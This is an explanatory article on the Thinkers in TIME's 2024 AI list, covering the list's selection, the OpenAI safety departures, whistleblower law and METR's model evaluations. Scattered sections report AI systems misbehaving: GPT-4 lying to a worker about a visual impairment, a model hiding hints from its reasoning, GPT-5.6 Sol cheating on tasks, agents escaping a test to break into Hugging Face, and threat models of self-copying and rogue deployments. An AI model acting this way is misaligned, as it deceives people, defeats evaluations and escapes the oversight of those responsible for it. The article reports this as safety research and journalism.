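# The Thinkers on TIME's 2024 list of the most influential people in AI

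## How TIME chose the list and who the Thinkers were

The TIME100 AI is a yearly list of the 100 people whom TIME, the American news magazine, judges most influential in artificial intelligence. TIME published the first list in September 2023 and the second on 5 September 2024. The editors sort the names into four groups, and the 2024 list has 15 Leaders, 25 Innovators, 23 Thinkers and 36 Shapers. Most of the Leaders run large companies. The Innovators are mainly founders and engineers who have built a product, with a few artists. Many of the Shapers are officials, investors or campaigners. The Thinkers are mainly researchers, authors and critics.

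TIME's list has 23 Thinkers and 99 entries across its four groups. It still names 100 people, because Saffron Huang and Divya Siddarth, who founded the Collective Intelligence Project together, share one entry among the Shapers. Some press reports, including Wu (2024) on the trade news site BTW, put the number of Thinkers at 24, which makes the four groups add up to 100.

### How the editors chose

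TIME's editors and reporters began by asking industry leaders and dozens of experts for nominations and recommendations, according to the magazine's press release (TIME, 2024). The staff also interviewed their own sources and consulted members of the 2023 list, according to an article by editor in chief Sam Jacobs published with the 2024 list (TIME, 2024). Emma Barker and Ayesha Javed led the team, and the final choice was editorial.

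TIME published no scores or shortlist with either account, and it did not explain what it counted as influence or name the people it had asked. The missing names matter somewhat because the nominators included leaders of the industry under review, and three of the Thinkers belonged to the 2023 group that TIME consulted. It is unknown whether any of the three gave advice, or about whom.

The editors did state one preference openly. They were looking for the best "new additions" to a community that they had started the year before, and 91 of the 100 people on the 2024 list had not been on the first one. A comparison with the 2023 names, which the Daily Tribune, a Philippine newspaper, reprinted by group, identifies the returning members. (The reprint leaves out Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, whom TIME's own 2023 page includes.) Six of the nine sat in other groups in 2024: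 Huang, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis, Mustafa Suleyman, Dario Amodei and Eric Schmidt. The other three were Thinkers both times:

- Yoshua Bengio, who held the same post at the Mila research institute in Montreal in both years.
- Ilya Sutskever, whom TIME had listed in 2023 as chief scientist of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and who had since left to start a company.
- Jan Leike, whom TIME had also listed at OpenAI and who had moved to its rival Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models.

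The remaining 20 Thinkers were new. This turnover reflects the editors' taste for newcomers more than changes in influence, so the list is closer to a yearly selection of new people than to a ranking. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio for work on deep learning, were Thinkers in 2023 but not in 2024. Hinton won the Nobel Prize in Physics a month after the second list came out. TIME's staff probably left him out because they had already profiled him, not because they thought he had stopped mattering.

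The division between the Thinkers and the other groups is also loose. Geoffrey Irving, the research director of the UK AI Safety Institute, is a Thinker, while Jade Leung, the same institute's chief technology officer, is a Shaper. Chris Olah and Dario Amodei both co-founded Anthropic but are in different groups. John Jumper, who led the research team behind the protein-folding system AlphaFold, is an Innovator. TIME did not explain these placements. They affect any count of what the Thinkers believe, because moving a handful of people into or out of a group of 23 would change the proportions.

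### The Thinkers and their posts

Some of the Thinkers' job titles, and much of what they argue about, depend on a few terms.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a hypothetical AI system that OpenAI describes as generally smarter than humans. Definitions vary, even within OpenAI, whose charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. A system could meet the charter's definition but not the broader one if it did most paid jobs well but still struggled with things any adult can do. Two people who predict different dates for AGI may therefore be predicting different events.

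Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. This is a higher bar than AGI, however AGI is defined. Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, set out to build such a system.

Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend. This is difficult because developers cannot write an intention directly into a model. They train it on something they can measure, such as the approval of human raters, and the model can learn to win approval in ways its developers never wanted. Alignment is narrower than AI safety, which also covers the harm people might deliberately do with a system that obeys them.

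The table lists all 23 Thinkers with the posts TIME listed for them, grouped by type of workplace. The academic posts of two professors come from separate sources. 机器之心 (2024), a Chinese news outlet that covers AI, names Ben Zhao's chair at the University of Chicago, and TIME's profile *Ethan Mollick* (2024) gives Mollick's position at Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school.

| Thinker | Post in September 2024 | Kind of organisation |
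|---|---|---|
| Amanda Askell | Member of technical staff, Anthropic | AI company |
| Jan Leike | Alignment science co-lead, Anthropic | AI company |
| Chris Olah | Co-founder, Anthropic | AI company |
| Ray Kurzweil | Principal researcher and AI visionary, Google; author | AI company |
| Iason Gabriel | Research scientist, Google DeepMind | AI company |
| Patrick Lewis | Director of machine learning, Cohere | AI company |
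| Ilya Sutskever | Co-founder, Safe Superintelligence | AI company (own start-up) |
| Andrej Karpathy | Founder, Eureka Labs | AI education company (own start-up) |
| Albert Gu | Assistant professor, Carnegie Mellon University; co-founder, Cartesia | University and own start-up |
| Andrew Yao | Dean, Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences, Tsinghua University | University |
| Ben Zhao | Professor of computer science, University of Chicago; inventor of Nightshade | University |
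| Ethan Mollick | Professor, Wharton; author of *Co-Intelligence* | University |
| Yoshua Bengio | Founder and scientific director, Mila – Quebec AI Institute | Research institute |
| Beth Barnes | Founder and head of research, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) | Research nonprofit |
| Katja Grace | Co-founder and lead researcher, AI Impacts | Research group |
| Amba Kak | Co-executive director, AI Now Institute | Policy institute |
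| Chinasa T. Okolo | Fellow, Brookings Institution | Think tank |
| Geoffrey Irving | Research director, UK AI Safety Institute | Government body |
| Becky Pringle | President, National Education Association | Teachers' union |
| Dwarkesh Patel | Host, *Dwarkesh Podcast* | Media |
| Marques Brownlee | YouTuber | Media |
| Helen Toner | Former OpenAI board member | Past post only |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Former governance researcher, OpenAI | Past post only |

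TIME identified Toner and Kokotajlo by their former roles at OpenAI, though Toner was then working at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The editors seem to have found their history at OpenAI newsworthy. OpenAI's board, which included Toner, had fired Altman in November 2023, and several of the company's safety staff left in the months after he returned. Jacobs recalled these events in the article on the selection and wrote that safety concerns "animate many of the individuals recognized" in the issue.

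TIME used the word "Thinker" broadly. Yao, at 77, was the oldest person on the whole list, while Patel was 23, according to TIME's *Dwarkesh Patel*. Pringle leads a union and Brownlee reviews consumer technology. Four of the 18 people on the magazine's cover were Thinkers: Brownlee, Kak, Kurzweil and Toner.

### TIME's ties to the companies

TIME had financial ties to some of the companies whose people it was judging, and it disclosed them. In June 2024 it signed a licensing agreement that gives OpenAI access to TIME's archive. TIME's owner, Marc Benioff, is the chief executive of the software company Salesforce, which is an investor in Anthropic. In the article on the selection, Jacobs wrote that media companies "like TIME" were now partnering with leading AI companies, but did not name a partner.

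A natural check is to count heads by employer. Only companies with a disclosed tie or more than one Thinker appear here.

| Company | Thinkers (of 23) | Whole list (of 100) | TIME's tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3 | 4 | Salesforce is an investor |
| Google, including Google DeepMind | 2 | 6 | None among those above |
| OpenAI | 0 | 2 | Licensing agreement |
| Salesforce | 0 | 1 | Same chief executive as TIME's owner |

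The OpenAI agreement had no apparent effect in the company's favor on the choice of Thinkers. The group includes no current OpenAI employees and at least six people who had left the company. Among those six are Toner, Kokotajlo, Sutskever and Leike. The others are Olah, who once led interpretability research there (the study of what happens inside a neural network when it produces an answer), and Karpathy, who was a founding member, according to the University of Toronto's *U of T CS alumni among Time magazine’s TIME100 most influential people* (2024).

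Anthropic is the harder case because it has three of the 23 Thinkers, more than any other company. Favouritism could explain that, but so could the fact that Anthropic employs many AI safety researchers and TIME was choosing researchers in a year when safety departures were a leading story. Deciding between these explanations would require the shortlist, or at least some idea of which comparable people at Google DeepMind and elsewhere the editors passed over. Three names are too few to support an accusation of favouritism, but they don't rule it out either, since a conflict of interest can affect the tone of a profile or the choice between two near-equal candidates without showing in the totals.

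The events around the list show the commercial side more plainly. TIME announced a dinner in San Francisco on 16 September 2024, sponsored by the consulting firm Cognizant and the computing company Northern Data Group, with Kak, Kurzweil and Okolo among the speakers. It then planned a series of talks at Dreamforce, Salesforce's annual conference. Patel and Kak were on that programme alongside Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and TIME arranged to hand out a special print edition of the list there. The list thus gave Salesforce, the owner's other company, an attraction for its conference. These events are evidence of how TIME used the list, but only weak evidence of how it chose the names.

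TIME also disclosed that two of its reporters, Harry Booth and Tharin Pillay, came to it through the Tarbell Fellowship, a programme for early-career journalists. The fellowship's main funder was Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that also funds a good deal of AI safety research and whose president, Cari Tuna, was one of the 15 Leaders. TIME stated that it is editorially independent of both the funder and the fellowship. According to the bylines in TIME's *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2024* (2024), Booth wrote the profiles of Kurzweil and Leike, and Pillay wrote those of Gu, Karpathy and Yao. Tuna's profile is credited to "TIME Staff".

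For the Thinkers, this tie arguably matters more than the licensing agreement, because a funder known to be concerned about AI risk might be expected to favour people who share that concern. The five profiles offer little evidence of this. Leike is the only one of the five whose job was safety research, and Kurzweil is among the best-known optimists in the field. But the bylines don't show who argued for including each person.

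### Returns on later lists

TIME has continued the list each year, announcing the third in late August 2025 (TIME, 2025) and publishing *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2026* on 27 August 2026 (TIME, 2026). Beth Barnes, whose organisation METR tests whether AI models can do dangerous things, appeared again on the 2026 list.

The later lists also added economists. None of the 23 Thinkers in 2024 held a post as an economist, although Mollick studies AI at work from a business school. In 2025 TIME added Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia. *UVA Darden’s Anton Korinek Named to TIME’s List of Most Influential People* (Perez, 2025) says his research on the economic effects of AI covers both its uses in white-collar work and its risks. David Autor, a labour economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, joined in 2026 (TIME, *David Autor*, 2026).

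## The departures from OpenAI: Kokotajlo, Leike, Sutskever and Toner

Helen Toner, Daniel Kokotajlo, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike all left OpenAI between November 2023 and May 2024. Toner was a director, Sutskever was a director and the chief scientist, and Kokotajlo and Leike were researchers. They left for different reasons, and only Sutskever praised the company when he left.

### The vote to remove Altman

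In 2023 a nonprofit board still controlled OpenAI, and its directors had a duty to the company's mission rather than to investors. On 17 November four of the six directors, Toner, Sutskever, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. The only reason they gave was that he had "not been consistently candid" with them.

According to TIME's *Helen Toner*, Altman's allies used the directors' silence to build a campaign for his return. Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, joined the campaign, as did most of the staff, whose equity seemed likely to lose most or all of its value. Sutskever changed sides, reportedly under pressure from colleagues, according to TIME's profile of him. Altman returned after five days, and of the four directors who had voted against him, only D'Angelo kept a seat on the board.

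In May 2024, Toner explained the vote. She alleged that Altman had hidden his financial ties to OpenAI's start-up fund, given the board inaccurate information about safety processes, and lied to other directors to try to push her out. Two of the new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, rejected her account and pointed to an independent review. According to TIME, the review found that Altman had not acted improperly. OpenAI's summary, published in March 2024, reported a narrower conclusion by the law firm WilmerHale, that his conduct "did not mandate removal". OpenAI did not release the full report.

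In an October 2025 deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sutskever described a 52-page memo to the independent directors that accused Altman of a pattern of lying. Much of its material came from Mira Murati, then chief technology officer. So Toner was not alone in distrusting Altman, although the memo doesn't establish whether each of her charges was true.

### Kokotajlo and the non-disparagement agreement

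Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on governance, the rules and institutions that should control AI. He resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. He then refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company.

Such an agreement differs from a confidentiality agreement, which protects secrets. A non-disparagement agreement can forbid criticism that rests entirely on public information. OpenAI's version worked in three steps, which Kelsey Piper described in Vox in May 2024:

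1. Staff received much of their pay as equity, and over time this equity vested, which normally means that it belongs to the employee for good.
2. On leaving, they received a general release to sign, which included a lifelong promise not to criticise OpenAI. The terms also barred them from revealing that the promise existed.
3. If they did not sign within 60 days, OpenAI's documents allowed it to cancel the equity they had already earned.

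Kokotajlo's stake was worth about $2 million, according to TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* (2024). He estimated that it made up around 85% of his family's net worth. The arrangement also made it hard for outsiders to interpret the silence of other former staff, who might have been content or might have signed.

OpenAI backed down within days of Piper's article. Altman wrote that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and that the clause should not have been in its documents. OpenAI then released former employees from the promise, except where the company had made the same promise in return. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) credits press coverage for the change, since the law gave Kokotajlo little protection. Kokotajlo therefore did not lose the $2 million, but he could not have known he would keep it when he refused.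 He was still bound by confidentiality obligations when he spoke to TIME.

### The superalignment team and its 20%

Sutskever and Leike jointly led OpenAI's superalignment team, which the company set up in July 2023 to find ways of controlling AI smarter than people. OpenAI gave the team four years and promised it 20% of the company's computing power. This kind of work needs a lot of computing power because researchers have to train and test large models to find out whether a method works.

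Sutskever and Leike, who led a safety team at OpenAI, resigned in mid-May 2024. Sutskever said he believed that OpenAI would build AGI safely. Leike publicly criticized the company in a statement that Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) quotes at length. He wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and was sometimes "struggling for compute", and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI disbanded the team the same week.

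Sources differ on how much computing power OpenAI had promised the team. Fortune (2024) described the pledge as 20% of the company's *existing* computing resources, which fits OpenAI's own announcement of 20% of the compute "secured to date", over four years. TIME's *Jan Leike* (2024) gives it as 20% of the company's *total* resources. The gap between the two readings widens as the company's computing capacity grows. If OpenAI had 100 units of capacity in July 2023 and 1,000 a few years later, the first reading would still give the team 20 units, or 2% of the later total, while the second would give it 200.

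Altman thanked Leike in his reply and promised to do more, but he did not answer the charge about compute. In August 2024 he restated the commitment as "at least 20% of the computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company". This may have enlarged the total from which the 20% came, but it also widened the range of work that counted beyond research on controlling superintelligence to include, for example, filters that stop a chatbot from giving dangerous advice. By then the team to which OpenAI had made the original promise no longer existed.

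Leike's charge looks broadly right. Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune in May 2024 that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that the company had repeatedly turned down the team's requests. His sources, people familiar with the team, were anonymous, but Altman gave no figures to contradict them.

Other safety staff also left. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) in August that OpenAI had gone from about 30 people working on the safety of AGI to about 16. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* counts superalignment as the first of three safety groups that OpenAI has split up. The second worked on readiness for AGI. The third, the preparedness team, assessed whether models could cause catastrophic harm, and OpenAI split it up in August 2026. Splitting up a team removes the group that could say the company had broken a specific promise to it,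 though it need not mean less safety work, since the same people can continue elsewhere in the company.

### The "right to warn" letter

On 4 June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of the 13 signed anonymously. Yoshua Bengio, another of the Thinkers, endorsed it. The signers argued that AI companies have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, and that ordinary whistleblower law does not help because it protects people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. They asked companies to commit to four things:

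- Companies should not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and should not take away vested equity in retaliation.
- They should give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
- They should support a culture of open criticism, in which staff can speak publicly about risks as long as they protect trade secrets.
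- They should not retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

OpenAI had already conceded most of the first request. The last request is the hardest for a company to accept, because it lets employees judge when the other channels have failed, and a wrong judgement could expose information that helps competitors or attackers. The signers answered that staff have nowhere else to go without a working internal channel. Their scheme would give a company that wanted to keep its secrets a good reason to build one.

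The letter did not describe any particular danger inside OpenAI, so it was easy to support but hard to check. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* described it as part of a familiar pattern at technology companies, in which enthusiasm for a safety or ethics team fades, its funding shrinks, idealistic staff speak out, and the company eliminates the team in a reorganisation while saying that its work is now everyone's job.

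thezvi's *OpenAI #8* notes that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the superalignment team whom OpenAI had fired that April, gave his account of the dismissal at about the same time. OpenAI had accused him of leaking. He said the supposed leak was a safety planning document he had shared with outside researchers for comment after removing sensitive material.

### Leike and scalable oversight

Leike is the most hopeful of the four. He told TIME that working on alignment always feels like "a race against time", but that he was optimistic about solving the problem. He gave scalable oversight as his main example of progress.

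Scalable oversight is a set of methods that help people judge AI work too complex for them to check on their own. Training a model on the approval of human raters stops working when the raters can't tell good work from bad. If a model writes a long program with a hidden flaw and the rater approves it, the training rewards the flaw, or even rewards hiding it.

One remedy is to train a second model to criticise the first. McAleese and colleagues (2024), including Leike, tested this at OpenAI in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. They paid people to insert bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each bug as if they had found it in a review. Because the researchers knew where the bugs were, they could train a critic model to find them and measure how well it did. On errors that ChatGPT had made by itself, reviewers preferred the critic's comments to a human's in 63% of cases. The critic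 also reported bugs that did not exist, but people working with it made fewer false reports than the critic alone.

The method relies on criticism being easier to check than the original work. That is often true of code, where a person can run the line the critic flagged, but less clearly true of a research plan or a political strategy. Someone also has to check the critic, particularly if it comes from the same training process and shares the first model's faults. Leike expects smaller, trusted models to do a growing share of the work of aligning larger ones. For this to work, each model has to be trustworthy enough to supervise the next, and an early mistake could carry over into later models.

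At Anthropic, Leike has continued to study whether people can supervise models by reading what the models write. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025), which Leike also co-wrote, describes an experiment that added hints to the right answer to test questions. When the hint changed the answer, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning only about a quarter of the time, so an overseer who relied on that reasoning would usually have missed why the model answered as it did. In January 2026 Leike nevertheless wrote that alignment, though unsolved, increasingly looked solvable.

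### Kokotajlo's forecasts

Kokotajlo was much more pessimistic. He told TIME that "a sane civilization would not be proceeding" with such a powerful technology until it had a better idea of how to keep it safe. He worried that AGI could cause a catastrophe and, separately, that it would concentrate power in the hands of whoever controlled it. Better alignment would help with the first problem but could worsen the second, because a perfectly obedient system gives its owner more power than an unreliable one.

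Kokotajlo later founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and in April 2025 published *AI 2027* with Scott Alexander and three other authors. It is a detailed scenario in which an imaginary American company automates programming and then AI research itself, so that each generation of AI speeds up work on the next. China steals one of the models, and the race leaves little time to investigate signs that the newest system is deceiving its makers. *AI 2027* has two endings. In one, the company continues and AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, the company slows down and regains control of its AI, but a small committee ends up with enormous power.

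Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was already 2028 when *AI 2027* came out. In November 2025 he wrote that progress had been somewhat slower than in the scenario and that his estimate was now around 2030, with a lot of uncertainty. In April 2026 his group brought his date for fully automated coding forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. Revisions of a year or two in either direction are what one would expect from someone updating on evidence, and they suggest that the order of events in *AI 2027* deserves more weight than its dates.

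### Sutskever's company and the race

Sutskever declined TIME's request for an interview. His spokesperson said he was in "Monk Mode". In June 2024 he had announced Safe Superintelligence, a company that would build advanced AI without selling products along the way, to avoid getting "stuck in a competitive rat race". TIME called this implied description of OpenAI his strongest public criticism of the company so far.

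Safe Superintelligence raised about $3 billion in its first year, without having a product. Sutskever took over as chief executive in July 2025, after co-founder Daniel Gross left for Meta. That November he told Dwarkesh Patel, also one of the Thinkers, that he had come to see more value in releasing AI gradually, because people find it hard to prepare for something they haven't seen. This weakens the company's original case for staying out of the market.

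According to TIME's profile, Safe Superintelligence was at least the third company, after OpenAI and Anthropic, whose founders believed they could build superintelligence more safely than their competitors. TIME added that "with each new entrant, the race has only accelerated". The race did accelerate as these companies entered, but the remark also implies that they caused the acceleration, and the evidence for that differs by company.

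OpenAI is the clearest case, because ChatGPT's success in late 2022 pushed Google and others to release rival products quickly. Anthropic's effect is harder to isolate, though by building some of the strongest models it has certainly given OpenAI and Google another competitor to keep up with. Safe Superintelligence was three months old when TIME published its list, and had mainly attracted money and researchers. The founders of all three companies could reply that others would have built the technology anyway, a claim no one can test.

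*September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in an essay that month for the industry to slow the improvement of its models. Altman agreed the same day and said OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment. Late in the month, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis endorsed Amodei's essay but made no similar commitment.

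An organisation outside the race could hardly have drawn that response from Altman, so the episode somewhat supports the idea that a safety-minded company gains influence by competing. But the response came very late, after AI agents from several companies had broken into outside systems. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, had also just resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". On balance, TIME's remark holds up for OpenAI and probably for Anthropic, but it was premature for Safe Superintelligence.

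### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI again faced accusations over its treatment of safety staff in October 2026, when news broke that it had fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of an incident that summer in which its agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI had asked METR, the evaluation group that Beth Barnes founded after leaving the company, to examine the incident independently.

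OpenAI says the three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, according to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company called this a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not disclose details.

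The three researchers dispute this. Korbak, the technical contact for METR, said OpenAI told him only verbally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the stated reason was access to an executive's email, which the company had granted for recruiting and failed to remove on request. Balesni had worked with other companies on keeping AI models open to monitoring, and the three wrote in a joint letter that Balesni had carefully removed sensitive details before sharing material. They also denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to the press, and feared that the company would use the firings to justify giving outside auditors less access. OpenAI denied abandoning its safety commitments, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

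Without the investigation's findings, outsiders can't tell which account is right, and both may be partly true. An employee whose job is to inform an auditor constantly handles sensitive material, and may break a rule on handling it while doing what the job requires. The effect on colleagues is much the same either way, because if staff can't tell what the three did wrong, they are safer telling auditors less.

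The 2024 reforms would not have prevented this dispute. They stopped OpenAI from using equity to silence former employees, but a current employee risks losing a job. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman at the end of October asking him to protect whistleblowers.

### Toner's case for outside oversight, and the law since 2024

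Toner has argued since 2024 that companies cannot be relied on to govern themselves. She and McCauley wrote in the Economist that self-regulation would be unenforceable without external oversight, "especially under the pressure of immense profit incentives". She told TIME that companies that welcomed regulation in general were lobbying harder against it as the rules became concrete. She endorsed no particular bill, preferring that governments try different approaches and adjust them based on the results. Toner has remained at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, where she became interim executive director in 2025.

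Whistleblower protection has so far developed piecemeal, as she described. California passed the first significant American law on the subject, SB 53, in September 2025. It bars developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against certain employees who report a catastrophic risk. It also requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel, much like the one proposed in the right-to-warn letter.

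The law has considerable limits. Sayidali and colleagues point out that a risk counts as catastrophic only if it could cause more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who is covered. The final text protects staff whose work involves assessing or managing serious safety risks, so an engineer who came across a problem by accident might not qualify. It covers reports to the authorities and to people inside the company with the power to act, but not disclosures to the press or to an outside evaluator such as METR.

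A federal law could go further. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect employees who warn of a "substantial and specific" danger to national security or to the public's health or safety, even if nothing illegal has happened. That would address the right-to-warn signers' main complaint about existing law. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections, with contractors included, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. As of August 2026, Congress had not passed either version.

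## Researchers who study how to make AI safe

A law that protects whistleblowers helps only if someone at the company can tell that a model is dangerous. Besides Leike, eight of the Thinkers worked on how to recognize a dangerous model or what to do about one. Beth Barnes and Geoffrey Irving ran tests on models, Chris Olah studied their internal workings, and Katja Grace asked other researchers what they expected. Amanda Askell and Iason Gabriel worked on how an AI system should behave, while Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao combined research with appeals to governments.

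### Barnes and capability evaluations

Barnes left OpenAI in 2022 and founded the group that became METR, where she was head of research in 2024 and is now chief executive. In TIME's profile *Beth Barnes* (2024), she said that being "an independent voice" was a big factor in leaving. She wanted to speak directly to policymakers and other companies without an employer's communications staff objecting.

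A capability evaluation is a test of whether a model can do things that would make it dangerous. An ordinary benchmark is usually just a set of questions with known answers. METR instead starts from the harm and works backwards, as Barnes explained to Filan, in *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*:

1. The researchers write a threat model, which is a story of how something very bad could happen. In one such story, a model copies itself onto outside computers and keeps running there.
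2. They work out what the model would have to do, such as finding criminals who will rent it servers while a government tries to prevent this.
3. They turn these activities into tasks that they can run and score repeatedly. The tasks lose some realism here, because the researchers can't let a model commit real crimes.
4. They run the model on practice tasks and remove failures that have nothing to do with ability, such as a website blocking the test machine as a bot. Then they run it on a separate set of tasks and record the results.

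A success is stronger evidence of what a model can do than a failure is of what it can't, because a model that fails may only have needed a better prompt. Barnes told Filan that METR had no systematic way to rule out some untried trick that would make a model much more capable. Comparisons with people are noisy too. One Anthropic engineer scored nothing on a METR task after spending all the available time on an ambitious approach that didn't work.

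TIME's profile opens with a 2023 experiment by Barnes's team, then part of the Alignment Research Center. GPT-4 got a freelance worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a test that websites use to keep out bots, by claiming to have a visual impairment. TIME concluded that the model could "purposely deceive people", but also reported that the researchers had to give it a hint. The experiment is good evidence that GPT-4 could lie convincingly with help, but much weaker evidence that it would decide to lie on its own.

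Barnes warned TIME of "catastrophic societal-level risks" from fully autonomous AI without suitable safeguards. In 2023 she had helped Anthropic develop its Responsible Scaling Policy, a pledge to pause development at certain thresholds until the company had the right tests and safeguards. She still expected voluntary policies to fall short: "Eventually, we'll need regulation." In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the unconditional promise to pause, and its *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists further changes to the thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons. Some of these changes may be sensible, but they support her argument for regulation by showing that a company can change the limits it sets for itself.

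### How long a task can a model complete?

METR is best known for a chart showing the length of tasks that AI models can complete. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which METR predicts a model will succeed half the time, with length measured by how long a human expert takes. To find it, METR times people on software tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve of the model's success rate against task length.

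*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. This means that the model has an estimated 50% chance of succeeding at a task of that length, not that it worked for 12 hours or could stand in for a programmer for that long. If *h* is the 50% horizon and *t* is the length of a task, the fitted odds of success are (*h*/*t*)^*k*, where *k* measures how quickly the model gets worse as tasks get longer. The table assumes for simplicity that *k* = 1, so doubling the length of a task halves the odds.

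| Time a human expert needs | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 6 hours | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 12 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 24 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |

On these numbers, the model's 80% horizon would be only three hours. For an employer who needs reliable work, that figure matters more than the 12 hours.

The horizon has doubled every four to seven months since 2023, according to TIME's *Beth Barnes* (2026), which projects that AI could complete month-long tasks by 2030. If the pace held, a model would reach that point sooner, between mid-2027 and mid-2028, because a working month is about 167 hours, just under four doublings from 12 hours.

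By mid-2026 METR was running out of tasks that were hard enough. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and that only 5 of the 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more. In June METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on some tasks. Its horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left those runs out, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of the three a robust measurement.

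Outside checks suggest that the trend is more reliable than any single time horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, though the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 to 30 minutes was a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

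A more serious objection is that the tasks are too tidy. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-style estimates with data on AI's work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the estimates were 33 and 41 times longer than the companies' data implied. Naam extrapolated the METR figures from another index, so the exact ratios are somewhat uncertain, but a gap that large is unlikely to be an artefact.

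METR's own findings support this. In 2025 it found that AI coding assistants slowed experienced programmers down, a result Barnes is proud to have published. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which Barnes co-authored, introduced longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But when models designed new evaluations, METR's staff judged none of them useful. The time horizon is therefore a good guide to how fast AI is improving at software work that a computer can check, but not to when it will take over jobs that depend on judgement.

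### METR's reviews of Anthropic

As models have become stronger, it has also become harder for METR to show that a model is too weak to be dangerous. In June 2026, METR tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find the upper limit of the model's abilities (METR, 2026). It still judged the model unlikely to be able to automate research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on trends and on information from Anthropic. METR has therefore put more work into examining how companies control their models.

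METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The pilot assessed whether AI agents inside a company could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. METR concluded that current models might already be able to start a small or temporary one. Within months, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face.

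In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophe. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

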